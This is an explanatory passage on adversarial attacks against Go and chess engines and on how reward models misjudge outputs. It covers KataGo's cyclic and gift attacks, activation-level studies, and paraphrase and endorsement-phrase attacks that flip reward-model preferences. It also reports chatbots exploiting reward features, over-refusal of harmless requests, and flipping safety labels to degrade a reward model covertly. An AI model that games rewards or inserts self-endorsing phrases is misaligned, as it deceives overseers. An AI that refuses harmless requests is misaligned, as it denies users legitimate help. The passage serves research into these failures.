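KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% through most of a game it lost. The negative logarithm used as the loss for reward models can also score these forecasts. A 99% forecast that turns out wrong gets a penalty of about 4.6, while a 50% forecast gets 0.69 whatever the result. KataGo would therefore have scored better in these games by forecasting 50% at every position. Its average penalty stayed well above the level for games against itself until about 40 or 50 moves before the end. In some games its forecast also swung wildly before consistently predicting defeat, whereas the adversary's forecasts changed slowly and were less confident.

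KataGo's 99% forecast of victory could be wrong in two ways. For most of the game, correct play would have won, so the forecast was wrong only about how KataGo would go on to play. After the last chance to save the ring had passed, the position was lost even with perfect play. Wang and colleagues found that the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after that point when KataGo had 1,600 visits per move. KataGo often kept forecasting victory until one move before the capture, so for several moves it was wrong about the position itself.

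An example from Tseng and colleagues shows how much a Go program's evaluation can depend on the ring. They built a position on an 11 by 11 board that Black should win, but their own program, using 512 visits, gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. They then changed one stone, which broke the ring but left Black winning, and White's estimated chance fell to 1.7%.

These scores alone could also come from a program that values rings for their own sake and correctly predicts that they will be captured, since a single score can be split into a description and a value in more than one way. But a Go program, unlike a reward model, has a separate source for the value of the outcome. When its search reaches the end of a game, it uses the actual result instead of the network's forecast. A program that valued rings for their own sake would keep them even when the search showed that this lost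 the game. With more search, KataGo often abandons the losing move and saves the ring in a way that wins, which shows that its forecast has improved while its aim has stayed the same.

### What more search repairs

The falling win rates in the table do not prove this by themselves, because a KataGo with more search might form fewer rings without judging them any better. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and is therefore less likely to eat a poisonous one, even if that person is bad at telling which ones are poisonous.

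An early, weak version of KataGo may have been protected this way. At one stage of training, the adversary got better at beating strong versions but worse at beating this one. Wang and colleagues think the weak version did not recognize the traps. It played more defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these moves happened to save its stones.

An expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost and picked the last position in each from which it could still have won. The ring was already on the board, so the test measured KataGo's judgement of the position rather than any habit of avoiding rings. At the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. It found a winning move in two positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000.

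The adversary partly made up for this by laying deeper traps. After it had trained against up to 131,072 visits, the average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 to 8.4, measured in games that KataGo lost with ten million visits. Even if only three moves were worth considering at each turn, looking 8 moves ahead instead of 6 would raise the number of lines of play from 729 to 6,561. The search also spends most of its visits on lines that the network rates highly, so when the network wrongly predicts safety, the search spends fewer visits on the lines that lead to the capture.

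Wang and colleagues took five more positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits for each. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. Unlimited search would remove the error, because every line of play would reach the game's actual result, but no computer can search that far in Go.

### Other programs and human players

The cyclic attack also works on programs that the adversary never trained against. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

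People do better once they understand the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server, without computer assistance. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several leading programs.

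The cyclic attack exploits a weakness that separately trained Go programs share, whereas the readable attacks on reward models hardly worked on any model but their target. The pattern that defeats KataGo is general, and a person can describe and reproduce it. The passing attack was much narrower. As its adversary improved against the latest KataGo, its win rate against an earlier version fell to about 22%.

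### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its training games from hand-picked positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary almost never won. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings of stones. Tseng and colleagues then tested later versions of this defence and two other defences.

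The gift attack is a new method found against KataGo's network of December 2023. It relies on a rule that forbids any move recreating an earlier whole-board position. The adversary arranges its stones so that KataGo gives up two stones, apparently predicting that it will capture one back. The rule forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under the rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Giving up the two stones would have gained KataGo nothing even if the recapture had been legal.

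Wu added positions from the gift attack and from a new cyclic attack to the training. By May 2024, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to 0%, and the new cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which made larger rings and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits.

Their second defence was nine rounds of attack and counter-training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, but the final adversary still beat the final KataGo in many games. Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It often won at 512 visits but rarely at 4,096,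 so the defence had some effect.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might lead KataGo to judge large groups badly. In a vision transformer, every patch of the board can draw directly on every other. The team trained the transformer from scratch through games against itself, and it won two of its three games against professionals. The original adversary, without further training, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and an adversary trained against it won far more often.

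| Defence | Attack | Win rate (KataGo's or the transformer's visits) | Attacker's computing as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger rings | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Final adversary of the series | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
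| Nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

Most of the compute in the last figure went into training the original adversary, which served as the starting point for the attack on the transformer. The extra training took the equivalent of 409 days on one standard GPU, compared with 563 for the transformer itself.

Tseng and colleagues propose a test that a program passes if it never loses a game that a person of ordinary skill could have won by taking over a few of its moves. The test does not depend on how much computation is used. None of the defended programs passes. Against most of the cyclic attacks, an amateur could capture the stones inside the ring before the ring itself was in danger.

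Tseng and colleagues report that ResTNet, another team's network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, resisted a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. The newest KataGo network they tested themselves dates from May 2024, the month KataGo began releasing a larger and stronger type of network.

In Go, the rules supply correct labels automatically and an attacker can make only legal moves, yet retraining on known attacks did not protect KataGo against new ones. The shortage of good labels is therefore not the only obstacle to making reward models robust. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Wang and colleagues found, however, that the retrained KataGo took more computing to beat than the original, and they think that much more training of this kind could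 make attacks require an impractical amount of computing.

### Errors without an attacker

Value networks also make large errors in positions that nobody designed to fool them. One example is the ladder, among the first tactics that beginners learn. One player chases a group diagonally across the board, and each side has only one sensible move at every step. The outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side, dozens of moves away. Many Go networks misjudge ladders, even with thousands of search visits. Wu solved the problem in KataGo by having an ordinary program work out the ladders and give the results to the network as an extra input. The success of this fix suggests that the network had lacked a fact about the position. The fix works only for weaknesses that the developer already knows about.

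*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a way to make a chess program expose its own misjudgements during training. At the opponent's turns, the search runs normally for a fixed number of visits, then divides later visits among the moves in the same proportions. If move A received three of the first five visits and move B two, A gets about 60% of later visits and B 40%, even if A turns out to lose. The program therefore plans against an opponent that searches only briefly, much as the Go adversary planned against KataGo's policy head. Because it plays against itself, it comes to favour moves that its own short searches misjudge.

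Most games under the ordinary search were drawn, but with a limit of five visits, decisive games were about as common as draws. From a quick look through the games, Joshi estimates that unusual tactical positions were 20 to 30 times as frequent with the limit. Joshi suggests that training on these positions could make programs harder to attack.

The method also helped a chess program that started without its queen. At 20,000 visits per move, the program won 82% of its games against a fixed opponent using the method and 25% using ordinary search, which had done better with only 800 visits. Ordinary search evaluates moves against strong replies that a weaker opponent will often miss. The accuracy of a forecast of who will win therefore depends on who is playing, which was also true of KataGo's forecasts while KataGo was still ahead.

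A search can prove the right answer to some Go problems. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, examined a program that works out whether a group of stones can be saved. Its network is small and specialised, so its mistakes are weak evidence about full-strength programs. In one problem, Black can survive by letting White capture several stones and then playing on the vacated points to capture White's stones. The network valued one position in this sequence at 0.99 for White, on a scale from −1 to +1, although Black wins. In a similar problem that White wins, it gave Black 0.99, which the search eventually lowered to −0.95. Shih and colleagues suspect that such sacrifices were too rare in the training data.

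The same program's answers also differed from the book of problems in two cases where the program had made no mistake. In one, the book gives a single correct first move, and the program proved that another works too. In the other, one version of the program saved Black's group by giving up two stones and keeping only a small area. The book counts this as a failure because a different move keeps more territory. The program made no factual error in that problem, but its training had rewarded only survival. The smaller area therefore already counted as a complete success, and more search would not have changed the program's choice.

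## Evidence from inside the networks

A lost game shows that KataGo's forecast was wrong, but not which step of the calculation failed. To find that step, researchers record a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They can then ask whether a real network described the input wrongly or used the description wrongly, a question that was easy to ask of the mushroom machine.

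### Counting liberties round a ring

KataGo's developer, Wu, has a hypothesis about why rings cause trouble. In a convolutional network like KataGo's, information from far away has to travel one point at a time through dozens of layers, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. Such a network could naturally count a group's liberties by keeping a running total that moves from stone to stone. If a total of 3 arrives at a stone from the east and the stone touches one more liberty, a total of 4 moves on to the west.

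Suppose a group of 12 stones has 3 liberties, each beside a different stone. If the stones form a chain, the running total reaches 3 by the last stone and stops. If they form a ring, the count keeps going around and includes the same liberties again, so the total is 3 after 12 steps, 6 after 24 and 9 after 36. The group still has only 3 liberties, but the network would rate it as very safe.

A correct method would have to track where each liberty came from, which is harder to learn. Training does little to reward such a method, because large rings in danger of capture arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, by Wu's estimate. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no problem because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

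Wu tested the idea by editing boards that KataGo misjudged. When Wu broke the ring but left the stones inside it surrounded, the misjudgement consistently disappeared. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties lay outside it or between the ring and the stones inside. Wu also found that three other convolutional Go programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, badly misjudged positions with rings. After such positions were added to KataGo's training, its forecasts for many of them shifted dramatically within two months, which fits the idea that examples had been too rare.

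The edits show that the ring matters, but not that the network passes a running total around it. Wu was more than 70% confident only in the general account, that convolution and scarce data are the main reasons, and allowed that the details could be wrong. Wang and colleagues report that an ordinary program gives KataGo's network liberty counts as an extra input. The network therefore has the right number for the stones now on the board. Any double counting would have to outweigh that input or affect a different estimate, such as how many liberties the group could gain later.

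The vision transformer also lost to the cyclic attack, which is a more serious difficulty. Wu had said that a transformer might or might not do better. Tseng and colleagues rule out convolution as the cause and suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on groups that form rings.

This result counts against only half of Wu's account, because scarce data could explain why both kinds of network fail. Convolutional networks may still double-count liberties, and the transformer may reach the same wrong answer in a different way. None of these experiments traced a liberty count through the layers of either network.

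Wang and colleagues came closest, using pairs of boards that differed by a stone or two. Only one board in each pair had a complete ring, but the best move and the safety of every group were the same on both. They compared KataGo's activations on the two boards at each of its roughly 40 main layers. Layer 26 has 256 channels, each a 19 by 19 grid of activations matching the board. Two of these channels, which they label M4 and K15, differed between the paired boards across the entire grid, and they found nothing comparable in earlier layers. The same channels stood out when they gave one ringed board to the old KataGo and to a version trained on such positions. As a check, they moved a stone on a board where the ring was already broken, and the two channels showed nothing unusual.

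Something at layer 26 therefore responds to the ring itself. Wang and colleagues point out that the error may start earlier, because the old and retrained networks begin to diverge several layers before that. A channel that changes at every point of the board also looks more like a summary of the whole position than a count for one group. To show that these channels cause the misjudgement, an experimenter would have to replace their values and see whether the forecast recovers.

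### Chess moves found and then dropped

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe experiments of that kind in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program and the strongest neural chess engine. They mainly tested its policy head, without search, on puzzles that have one clearly winning line.

Sandmann and colleagues' first method reads out the network's intermediate layers. Leela's network has 15 layers, and normally only the last one feeds the policy head. They switched off the contributions of every layer after a chosen one and passed the result to the policy head, which gave the moves the network would favour if it stopped there. These early answers make sense as chess, and their rating rises from about 600 after the first layer, a beginner's level, to 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 for the full network.

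In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at some middle layer of the network but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that met similar criteria but that the network solved. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network preferred a quiet move. Nearly half end in checkmate.

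The middle layers might have hit on these moves by luck. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the odds of the winning move fell. A large fall means that the network was using information held at that square. The large falls came at squares where later moves of the winning line would land, just as in the puzzles that the network solves. In one mate in two, the network had calculated the right continuation, but something else outweighed it. The final output still gave the winning move a probability of 5.8%, and cutting one connection, which carries information about the third move of the line back to the first, lowered that to 1.0%.

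Sandmann and colleagues suspected a preference for safe play, because the later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. To test this, they steered the network away from its emphasis on reducing threats by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations just before the last layer. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more than before and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

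The steering result is weaker evidence for an override than it looks. The same push also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than uncover a suppressed answer. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so a push towards aggression would help with them anyway. The point where the answer disappears is better evidence, because in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles the network still ranks the winning move first just before its final block of calculation.

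In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value head predicted a better result after the winning move than after the policy head's preferred move. It had an advantage over the policy head because it evaluated the board with the move already played.

Leela's failure looks like the reverse of KataGo's. KataGo seems to misjudge the ring itself, while Leela's network analyses the position correctly and then gives safety too much weight. This is a prediction error, because Leela's policy head learns to predict which move a search would choose, and safety is useful evidence of that in ordinary positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the policy head had predicted wrongly. A fault in the final weighting is an error of value only if the weights express the agent's preferences, and Leela's weights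 instead reflect how well each consideration usually predicts the search's choice.

### A reward as a sum of features

Researchers have documented the failures of reward models well but have rarely studied the mechanisms behind them, according to *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying them. The last layer of a reward model is convenient to analyze because it usually just multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. But a single activation seldom means anything on its own, because superposition makes many features share the same units.

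A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It learns a list of thousands of features and has to rebuild the reward model's activations from only a few of them at a time. Researchers then collect the texts on which each feature is most active and, as a rule, ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. The score becomes

r = z₁ × w₁ + z₂ × w₂ + … + z_M × w_M

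where zᵢ is the activation of feature i, wᵢ is its weight, and M is the number of features. In SARM, the interpretable reward model that Zhang and colleagues built from a language model's features, this formula is exact, because they attached the weights directly to the features. For an existing reward model it is an approximation, since an autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly.

The formula suggests a working test for distinguishing the two errors. The activations represent the text's properties, and the weights assign value to them. If a feature is active on a text that lacks the property it represents, or inactive on one that has it, the error is one of perception. The error is one of value if the feature is active where it should be but has the wrong weight.

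SARM provides a possible example of misperception. Feature 13950, which GPT-4o labelled as derogatory, offensive or illegal content, has a weight of −0.000828. The texts that activate it include a mild joke in which a bartender calls some customers "a bunch of sausages". An activation of 100 would take 0.0828 off the score. If the joke is harmless, the activation should be close to 0, and correcting it would remove the penalty. The negative weight would not need to change, because a reward model should lower the score for real abuse.

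As evidence of misvaluation, *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports features for padding and needless repetition that raise the reward. For example, a padding feature with a weight of 0.3 and an activation of 4 would add 1.2 to the score of an answer that makes every point twice. The activation is right because the answer is padded, but the weight should be zero or negative. Weights like this can arise because limited comparisons do not separate the intended reward from incorrect alternatives, as *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes.

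Changing the padding feature's activation from 4 to 0 would remove the same 1.2, so the arithmetic doesn't determine which number is wrong. That depends on whether the feature's label accurately describes the text.

Some failures fit neither half of the test well. Beigi and colleagues also found that stock refusal phrases earn reward. A refusal should earn reward when the request is dangerous but not when it is harmless, and a single fixed weight cannot do both. The reward model may need a separate feature that is active only when a refusal answers a harmless request, in which case the apparent bad weight is a gap in the model's description of the input.

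### What changed when researchers intervened

Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose, while other scores hardly changed. So in this reward model, unlike an ordinary one, an engineer can change how much a property counts toward the score without changing how the model detects it.

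Beigi and colleagues started from a chatbot's behaviour instead of its reward model. They compared its answers before and after reinforcement learning and reconstructed the reward by training a new network to score the later ones higher. The new network's rankings had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with those of the original reward models, where 1 is a perfect match. They then took known examples of answers that exploit the reward and flagged the features that contributed unusually heavily to their scores. They penalised these features and trained the chatbot further.

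In one experiment, the gap between the proxy and gold scores fell from 1.86 to 0.41. In another, the chatbot's refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and its refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 examples of the failure in advance, so it cannot catch a kind of failure nobody has thought of. The features also come from a reconstructed reward function, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different reward functions can produce the same chatbot. A feature with a bad weight in one of those functions need not exist in another.

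Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, studied reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. One of these models gave a score of 0.973 to a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5. Song and colleagues looked for features whose activations differed sharply between overrated wrong steps and all other steps. They replaced each such feature's activation with a range of typical values and averaged the resulting scores, so the final score no longer depended on how active the feature had been. In one solution, the score of a step that confused a triangle's area with its perimeter fell from 0.813 to 0.618, and the system then chose the correct answer. Average accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 57.3% to 60.2% across six combinations of language model and reward model.

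Editing the flagged features lowered the scores of overrated steps by only about 0.04 on average, so these features explain a small part of the overrating. Editing randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the flagged ones are relevant. But the experiment does not show that the errors were ones of perception, even though it worked by editing activations. Song and colleagues interpret the features as representing style and phrasing unrelated to correctness. If so, the features responded to something that was really in the text, and the error was their influence on the score. The reward model may also have failed to detect that the condition on x was impossible. An experimenter could test this by looking for a feature that responds to contradictions and checking whether it was active on that step.

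In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) found 32 safety-related features in a reward model and used them to rank about 102,000 comparisons by how strongly each favoured the safer response. They reversed the judges' choices in some of the top-ranked comparisons and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table gives the results for the smaller of their two models on a public benchmark.

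| Change to the training data | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Reverse a random 5% | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Reverse the top-ranked 5% | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| Remove the bottom-ranked 4% | 94.2 | 90.8 |

The features identify the comparisons from which a reward model learns about safety. But Shi and colleagues trained a whole network each time, so the reversed choices could have changed what the network detects, how it weighs what it detects, or both. They acknowledge that an attacker could use the same ranking to make a reward model worse at judging safety while its ordinary chat scores looked normal.

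### More than one way to divide a score

The test assumes that the autoencoder has found the right features, and here the factorisation problem returns. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's politeness p plus half its padding q:

r = p + 0.5 × q

A reward model might score an answer as p + 0.5 × q, where p is its politeness and q is its padding, so an answer with a politeness of 2 and a padding of 4 scores 4. If the features are politeness and padding, with weights of 1 and 0.5, the fault is the weight on padding, which should be zero. But the same score can be described using padding and a feature t, equal to p + 0.5 × q, which someone might label "considerate tone". With a weight of 1 on t and 0 on padding, every answer gets the same score as before, and p can still be recovered as t − 0.5 × q. Padding now has the correct weight, and the fault is that "considerate tone" is active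 on padded text. The error has moved from value to perception, although the reward model has not changed.

A sparse autoencoder would tend to learn the first division, because training favours fewer active features and a rude, padded answer activates one feature in the first division and two in the second. This is a reason to prefer the first division, but it does not prove that the reward model's calculation is divided in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann's result raises the same doubt about simple ways of splitting up an agent's behaviour.

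The choice of training data for the autoencoder matters too. Shi and colleagues trained one autoencoder on general text and then on safety comparisons, and another on general text alone. They used both autoencoders to analyse the same reward model. Reversing the top-ranked 0.5% of comparisons lowered the safety score to 83.1 with the first autoencoder, but only to 91.1 with the second.

The labels are also open to doubt because, as Song and colleagues point out, no one has a list of true labels to check them against. Shi and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o to rate how relevant 500 features were to safety, and the ratings were identical for more than 80% of the features. This shows that they largely agreed on the features' topics, which is easier than describing the features correctly. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory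 material. Yet the feature was more active on the responses that judges preferred, which were generally the safer ones. It may respond to any discussion of harm, including a refusal to help with it.

The bartender's joke has the same problem, because the type of error depends on how feature 13950 is labelled. If the label is changed to cover mockery of any kind, the feature was correctly active on the joke, and the error becomes one of value, because the feature's weight penalises friendly teasing as much as abuse.

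One way to check a feature's label is to edit the text. *RewardExplainer* (2026) takes this approach to explain a reward model's preferences. It asks a language model for possible reasons behind a preference, such as better reasoning or mere length, and requires that a small edit could add or remove each one. An experimenter could do the same with the joke, replacing the bartender's line first with a cruel insult and then with a compliment. If the feature is equally active on all three versions, it does not detect insults, so its activity on the original joke is not evidence that the reward model mistook the joke for an insult.

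## Consistency tests and the question of money pumps

An experimenter can also test a reward model without looking inside the network, by changing the wording of an answer but not its meaning. The score should stay about the same. If it changes a lot, an agent that acts on the scores might have inconsistent preferences, which a trader might be able to exploit.

### Absurd scores, coherent choices

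Wrong scores alone do not make an agent incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a theorem that, for a finite set of options, numbers can represent an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences are complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive. An agent that ranks options by a fixed score meets both conditions. If A scores more than B and B scores more than C, then A scores more than C, however absurd the scores are. An agent that chooses between gambles by maximising the average score is also coherent, because it maximises expected utility with the score as its utility function.

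In the gibberish attack, for example, one string of nonsense outscored GPT-5's story by 13 points. An agent that valued text by these scores would pay up to 13 points to exchange the story for the gibberish, and would then refuse to trade back. To pump this agent, a trader would need a loop of trades in which every trade raises the score by more than its fee. But the score changes around a loop add up to zero, so at least one trade must fail to raise the score, and the agent will turn it down.

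Losing at Go isn't a money pump either. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson describes the victim of a pump as someone who pays for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance the choices they would face. KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because it wrongly predicts what will happen. Someone who bet at the odds implied by its 99% forecasts would lose a great deal of money, but a person who keeps losing bets because of bad predictions may still have consistent preferences.

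### One outcome under two descriptions

This defence assumes that each outcome has one score. But a learned evaluator scores a description of an outcome, such as a text or a picture, and the same outcome can have many descriptions. Suppose outcome A scores 5 under one description and 3 under another, while outcome B scores 4. Suppose also that the agent counts money in the same units and that a trader charges 0.5 for each swap.

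| Event | What the agent holds | Score | Fees paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, under the low-scoring description | 3 | 0 |
| The agent swaps A for B | B | 4 | 0.5 |
| The agent swaps B for A | A, under the high-scoring description | 5 | 1 |
| The trader goes back to the old description | A, under the low-scoring description | 3 | 1 |

Each swap raises the score by 1 and costs 0.5, so the agent accepts both. It ends up with what it had at the start, minus 1. Ten rounds would cost it 10. The trader could leave B out, because an agent that doesn't recognise A under both descriptions would pay up to 2 to exchange A under one description for A under the other.

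The pump works only if the agent scores A afresh whenever the trader describes it differently. If the agent recognised A under both descriptions and used the average of its two scores, it would value A at 4 either way and would not pay to swap it for B. But in an evaluator factored into a part that describes the input and a part that values it, recognising A belongs to the describing part. If an evaluator reduced both descriptions to the same A before assigning a value, this trader could not exploit it.

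The scores in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) are enough to build a small pump of this kind. The researchers used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One of the smaller models gave "love" 2.28, "imagination" 2.84 and "LOVE" 3.25. If each swap had a fee of 0.3, an agent that used these scores would pay to exchange "love" for "imagination", and then "imagination" for "LOVE". If the trader then changed the word back to lowercase, the agent would have "love" again and be 0.6 poorer.

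### How finely to divide outcomes

One could reply that "love" and "LOVE" are different answers and the agent prefers capitals. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, which allows this reply. If the agent cares about the wording, A is a different outcome under each description, with its own score, and the agent's preferences are transitive. On this view, the trader damages the agent's property by changing the description, and the agent pays to have it repaired. Similarly, a householder who repaints a wall every time a vandal sprays it loses money but is not incoherent.

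The philosopher John Broome showed the problem with this reply in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look like a cycle. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when the alternative is Rome, so the two cases of staying at home are different outcomes. That makes four outcomes instead of three, and the cycle disappears. But if any difference can separate two outcomes, every cycle can be explained away like this, and transitivity no longer rules anything out.

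Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Cowardice might be such a difference, but capital letters presumably would not. The proposal is unwelcome to followers of David Hume, who hold that no preference is irrational by itself and that preferences only have to be consistent with one another. James Dreier suggested in 1996 that we instead find out whether Maurice cares about the difference. If he never noticed the cycle, or doesn't mind looking like a coward, his preferences are irrational after all.

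An experimenter could try a version of Dreier's test on an agent with a learned evaluator by telling it that both descriptions refer to A and seeing whether it still pays for the better one. As with the laboratory report on the mushroom, the experimenter would need separate evidence that the agent had understood the message.

The reply is weakest when the evaluator forecasts a fact. The winner of a chess game doesn't depend on how the position is written down, so two different forecasts for the same position can't both be right. A reward model that imitates a judge should score two wordings differently only if the judge would. If the evaluator's scores are the agent's own values, the reply is hard to refute, but it keeps the agent coherent by accepting that the agent really cares about capital letters and anything else that changes the score.

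### Rewording questions and answers

Christian and colleagues also had the ten models score answers when the question was about the "best" thing ever, and then the "worst". The scores for "best" closely matched those for "greatest", so the models were fairly consistent when the question changed very little. The scores for "worst" were not simply the reverse, since words such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well for both "best" and "worst", and many tokens scored badly for both. This is not incoherent, because the questions are different and a fragment of computer code is a bad answer to either.

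The framing of the question did affect which distinctions the models made. When the question was positive, most models' scores differed more among positive words than among negative ones. When the question asked for the "worst", this pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal. Christian and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which people chose between two holidays, one with many attractions and many drawbacks and the other with few of either. People tend to pick the eventful holiday both when asked which they prefer and when asked which to cancel. These answers conflict, since cancelling one holiday means taking the other. Developers usually ask judges which response is better, not which is worse, and Christian and colleagues think this may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses.

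The models also tended to overvalue common words. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, more frequent words still scored significantly higher in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect that the bias comes from the language models that developers used to build the reward models. If so, replacing a rare word with a common synonym could raise an answer's score without changing its meaning.

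Reward models normally score whole responses, and their scores are also sensitive to rewording. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered a standard benchmark in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. It mainly tested whether reward models still preferred the better response in each pair. Ten quotation marks around a response might justify a slightly lower score, but they should not change the ranking when both responses have them.

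The ranking often changed, and some edits pushed accuracy well below the 50% expected from guessing. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, every correct solution had its final answer in a box and every wrong one had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Even when an edit left the ranking unchanged, the scores sometimes changed drastically, and the trader in the example needs only a change in scores.

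To make a reward model more consistent, Wu and colleagues added a penalty to its training. If s is the score that a response y should get, and y′ is a paraphrase of y, the loss is

(r(y) − s)² + 10 × (r(y) − r(y′))²

Suppose s is 4 and the model scores the response 5 and its paraphrase 3. The loss is 1 + 40 = 41. If the model scored both 4.5, the loss would be 0.25. The table shows accuracy before and after the edits for a model with ordinary training and one trained with the penalty.

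| Part of the benchmark | Ordinary training, original → edited | With the penalty, original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in every row, and it helped with other kinds of edit even though the training used only paraphrases. But it also lowered accuracy on the original benchmark, and on safety the more consistent model was less accurate even on the edited inputs. Consistency alone is not enough to recommend a reward model, because a model that gave every response a 4 would be perfectly consistent but useless.

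*Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a search for paraphrases that reverse a reward model's preference between two responses. A program finds the five tokens in each response that most affect the score, and GPT-4o rewords the text at those points without changing its meaning. The search repeats these steps up to 15 times, stopping early if the preference reverses. On a set of comparisons about harmless responses, it reversed between 31% and 53% of the preferences that the four reward models had originally got right.

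The same project added a warning to the better response and an endorsement, such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users," to the worse one. This reversed between 27% and 76% of the correct preferences. The result is weaker evidence of inconsistency, because a warning adds a claim, and a judge who believed it would have reason to change their mind.

The proposed repair learns a correction to each score from the features of a sparse autoencoder. On the Llama reward model that the gibberish attack also fooled, the correction restored 81.3% of the preferences that added phrases had reversed, and 68.7% when the phrases were new to it. It restored only 20.5% of those reversed by paraphrases. Paraphrases are harder to correct because their effect is spread over many small changes of wording, whereas an added phrase tends to activate a few features strongly.

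Two models can also be about equally accurate but differ widely in consistency. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) gave reward models four responses in different styles and three phrasings of the same request. A model passed only if it ranked all four responses in the same order every time. A reward model that scores each response separately passed 58% of these tests, while a much larger language model that ranked the four responses together passed 16%. When choosing the better of two responses, the two models were right 70.0% and 69.8% of the time, respectively.

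Training can pass such inconsistencies on to a chatbot. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that prefers friendly answers if a prompt mentions one group but plain lists if it mentions another. A chatbot trained with that reward model learns to treat the two groups differently.

### Judges that compare two answers at once

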